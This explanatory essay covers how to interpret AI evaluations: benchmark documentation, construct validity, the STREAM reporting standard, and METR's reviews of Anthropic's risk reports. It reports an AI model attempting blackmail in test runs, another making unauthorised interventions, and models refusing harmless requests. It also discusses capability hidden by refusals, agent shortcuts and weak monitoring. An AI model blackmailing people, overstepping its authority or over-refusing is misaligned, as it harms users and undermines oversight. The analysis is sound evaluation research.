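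In June 2026, the site covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Reuel and colleagues drew several figures from it, and each needs interpretation.

They found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting, counting each combination of model, benchmark and metric once. For most benchmarks, the only basic settings were temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, and the maximum length of the output. Records for agents also had to include the evaluation plan and its limits, and none did. In 180 cases where a developer and an outsider had both tested a model on a benchmark, the outsiders' records had 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers' had none.

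These figures describe what the site's software collected, which may not include settings that a tester explains on a separate page. Some commercial models also don't let users choose the temperature, so a missing temperature isn't always a fault. Even a record with both settings may still be impossible to reproduce, because the signal doesn't cover details such as the hardware or the random seed.

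The median benchmark had only 3 of the 28 documentation fields (10.7%). This probably reflects the site's coverage more than the quality of the benchmarks' own documentation. The site takes most of the relevant information from automatically written summaries, called benchmark cards, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have one. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a card had an average of 93% of the fields, compared with 11% for those without. Since most benchmarks have no card, the median benchmark has a low score however good its original paper is.

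Of the model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party, so most scores have no independent check, at least in this collection. Results reported only by the developer were most common for agent benchmarks, at 15.1%, compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks.

Reuel and colleagues found that when several organisations reported the same metric for the same model, the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases (51.9%). Among all model-benchmark pairs with more than one reporting party, only 7.2% had such a gap. The collection has roughly 900 of these pairs, and for most of them the parties apparently hadn't published the same metric. The 51.9% is therefore the better guide to how often organisations disagree when they measure the same thing. However, it comes from a small group of models and benchmarks, and the rate of disagreement varies by benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice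 benchmark, 166 models had scores from at least two organisations, and only 6 entries had a gap above 5%.

Some of the gaps may not be real disagreements. The 5% threshold is the same for every benchmark and doesn't account for chance. On a test with 30 questions, two runs that differ on two questions are already 6.7 points apart. The software can also treat two different models or benchmarks as the same one. Reuel and colleagues cite Llama 3.2 scores on MMLU-Pro of 20.9% from one organisation and 61.8% from another. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, so the organisations may have tested different models.

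Reuel and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They also warn that developers could present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation, when it only shows that someone filled in the fields. For this reason the site gives no grades. It also has no structured field yet for contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, which is a serious gap for a benchmark like MATH, whose problems and solutions have been public since 2021.

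### What a test is evidence for

Even a fully documented score may lack construct validity, meaning it does not support the conclusion people draw from it. A score of 0.994 on MATH-500 is good evidence that a model can solve competition problems with short, checkable answers. It is weaker evidence that the model can write a proof, and weaker still that it is good at "reasoning" in general.

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many aimed to measure qualities with vague or disputed definitions, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. The paper recommends that benchmark developers define what they want to measure, choose tasks that represent it, and explain why the score supports their claim. Readers can check such a claim by asking what else could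 have produced a high score.

A model can often score well on a safety test by refusing everything. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic has warned against judging safety by refusal rates alone. A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect score on such a test but fail people who need help. Anthropic recommends also measuring how often a model rejects harmless requests. Suppose model A refuses 98 of 100 harmful requests and 60 of 100 harmless ones, while model B refuses 95 of the harmful requests and 3 of the harmless ones. Someone who sees only the results for harmful requests would pick A, although B refuses almost as many of them and is far more useful. Single-message tests have another weakness, because people often extract harmful information gradually, and a model that handles the first message well may not handle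 the fifth.

Alarming results also need careful interpretation. The Brazilian magazine Exame, in *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026), describes a 2025 experiment in which Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs. The researchers had deliberately left the model few alternatives, so the 96% isn't an estimate of how often it would do this in ordinary use. The experiment was meant to test whether the model was capable of such behaviour under pressure, and it showed that it was.

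Anthropic later reported that several newer models never attempted blackmail in the original test, but acknowledged that prior knowledge of the test could have influenced the results. Zero cases in 100 runs would put the true rate in that scenario below about 3%, but would be little evidence about other scenarios. In a follow-up study, Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorised interventions in 19 of 20 simulated runs, which gives a 95% interval of 76% to 99% by the usual formula. The researchers warned that 20 runs per model, in scenarios chosen to find faults, can't support a general safety ranking. More runs would narrow the interval but wouldn't make the scenarios more typical.

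Disputes about construct validity can also concern a whole line of research. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, criticises a paper in which Anthropic researchers measured whether models fail in consistent or scattered ways. They found that failures become more scattered as tasks get harder, and predicted that advanced AI would be more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. Kinne objects that the measure requires tasks with known correct answers, whereas many important failures will happen in open-ended work, which has none. This is a fair limit on the conclusion, because the evidence comes from a narrower set of tasks than the prediction covers, but it doesn't show that the prediction is wrong. The researchers also acknowledged that their method needs well-defined targets.

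### Results that would rule a danger in or out

The gap between a score and the conclusion drawn from it matters most when a developer uses the score to argue that a model is safe to release. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for such cases, covering benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They developed it with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

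STREAM's most useful requirement is probably that the report state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. Suppose a company tests its model on 100 questions about laboratory work with viruses, on which specialists average 40%. It could commit to ruling the capability out only if the 95% interval for the model's score is entirely below 40%. If the model then scores 32%, the interval extends to about 41%, so the company can't rule the capability out. Without the commitment, it could have described 32% as "below expert level" and released the model. A score above 40% might not rule the capability in either, because answering questions is easier than doing the work.

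A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one, because a dangerous model could score low by refusing to answer. STREAM therefore asks for reports to state which version of the model the testers evaluated, which safeguards were active, and what prompts and tools they used.

The standard also asks for

- an example question with the model's response
- the number of questions, the scoring method and how the testers created the grading criteria
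- the model used as an automated judge, and whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or another judge
- the average or best score, with its uncertainty and the number of runs
- the recruitment and performance of the human comparison group, or a reason for not having one.

McCaslin and colleagues explain that the details of the human comparison group matter because companies have described models as above the human average without making clear which humans they meant. Companies also change public benchmarks. For example, OpenAI turned a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into open-ended questions for its report on the o3 model. This made the test harder and more realistic, but readers could no longer compare the score directly with published scores on the original.

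STREAM has a less strict requirement for judges, which a company can meet by comparing its judge with another automated judge. The Rwandan study showed that this is a weak check, so a reader should look for agreement with human experts.

STREAM includes some questions about interpretation that are less common in other standards. It asks what evidence would prove the company's conclusion wrong, and whether the company wrote this down before the test. It also asks how much time people had to study the results before release, and whether they disagreed about what the results meant. A reader can reasonably have less confidence in a conclusion that a team reached in two days, or that several of its members disputed.

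Full disclosure would sometimes be dangerous. A sample question about making a virus more infectious, with a correct answer, could help the people the test is meant to guard against. Even the finding that a model is good at one step could show them where to start. McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving such details out of the public report, giving them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and including the third party's statement in the report. This seems a sensible compromise for questions and answers, but it doesn't justify withholding the number of questions, the uncertainty or the judge's error rate, which would rarely help an attacker.

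STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, not of the test. A company could meet every requirement and still use too easy a benchmark or draw the wrong conclusion from the result. But meeting the requirements would let readers notice these problems.

### What official guidance asks for

Under official guidance, regulators often get more information than the public does. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to send the European Commission's AI Office a report on their most capable models. The report includes evaluation results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more.

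Random sampling prevents the company from picking only flattering transcripts, but five is very few. If 10% of an agent's runs involved a shortcut, five random transcripts would include at least one such run only 41% of the time. The public sees at most a summary of the report. Companies publish one if it is needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive information.

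In the United States, NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks (AI 800-2) also covers reporting, but it is voluntary, so readers can't assume that a developer has followed it.

### Evidence that only the evaluator has seen

Readers can learn from an outside review whether unpublished evidence supports a company's public claims. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using Anthropic's fuller internal version of the report.

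Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They thought the report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. If safety depends on limited capabilities, a conclusion about July's models may not apply to their successors.

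The internal version also contained examples of Anthropic's monitoring that the public version left out. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only Anthropic's public report would therefore have overestimated the monitoring. The review corrects that impression, but readers still can't see the examples and judge for themselves how serious they are.

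How much readers can rely on a review depends partly on its terms. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR says it changed no conclusions and made only minor edits after Anthropic's feedback. The review was also fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's report, so METR could find weaknesses in the company's argument but not problems the company had missed or omitted.

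For a later assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR had far more access, including internal data and staff interviews. Anthropic could again redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended on the redacted material. In the resulting *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

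Scripps News, in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reports that Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration in Anthropic's AI development. METR published its estimate that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement for the size of the effect, and METR's own team had some disagreements about it.

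Reviewers can also reject a company's argument without concluding that the risk is high. In its earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the report didn't adequately support Anthropic's February 2026 conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR did not say that the models were dangerous, though a news headline could easily give that impression.

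Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that readers don't have to trust their judgement. Outside scientists would still have to trust that an evaluator wasn't lying, but they could draw their own conclusions from the evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, adds that publishing the evidence would expose evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly to the companies they assess. Readers can't identify such evaluators from a bare verdict of "low risk".

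The strongest objection to full transparency is that some evidence is hazardous or commercially valuable, and companies may give evaluators less access if they expect everything to become public. Cotra accepts that full transparency isn't possible. METR's own report on a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, included an appendix on its methods but left out its prompts and code. An outsider could follow METR's reasoning from the evidence it presented but not repeat the analysis that produced that evidence.
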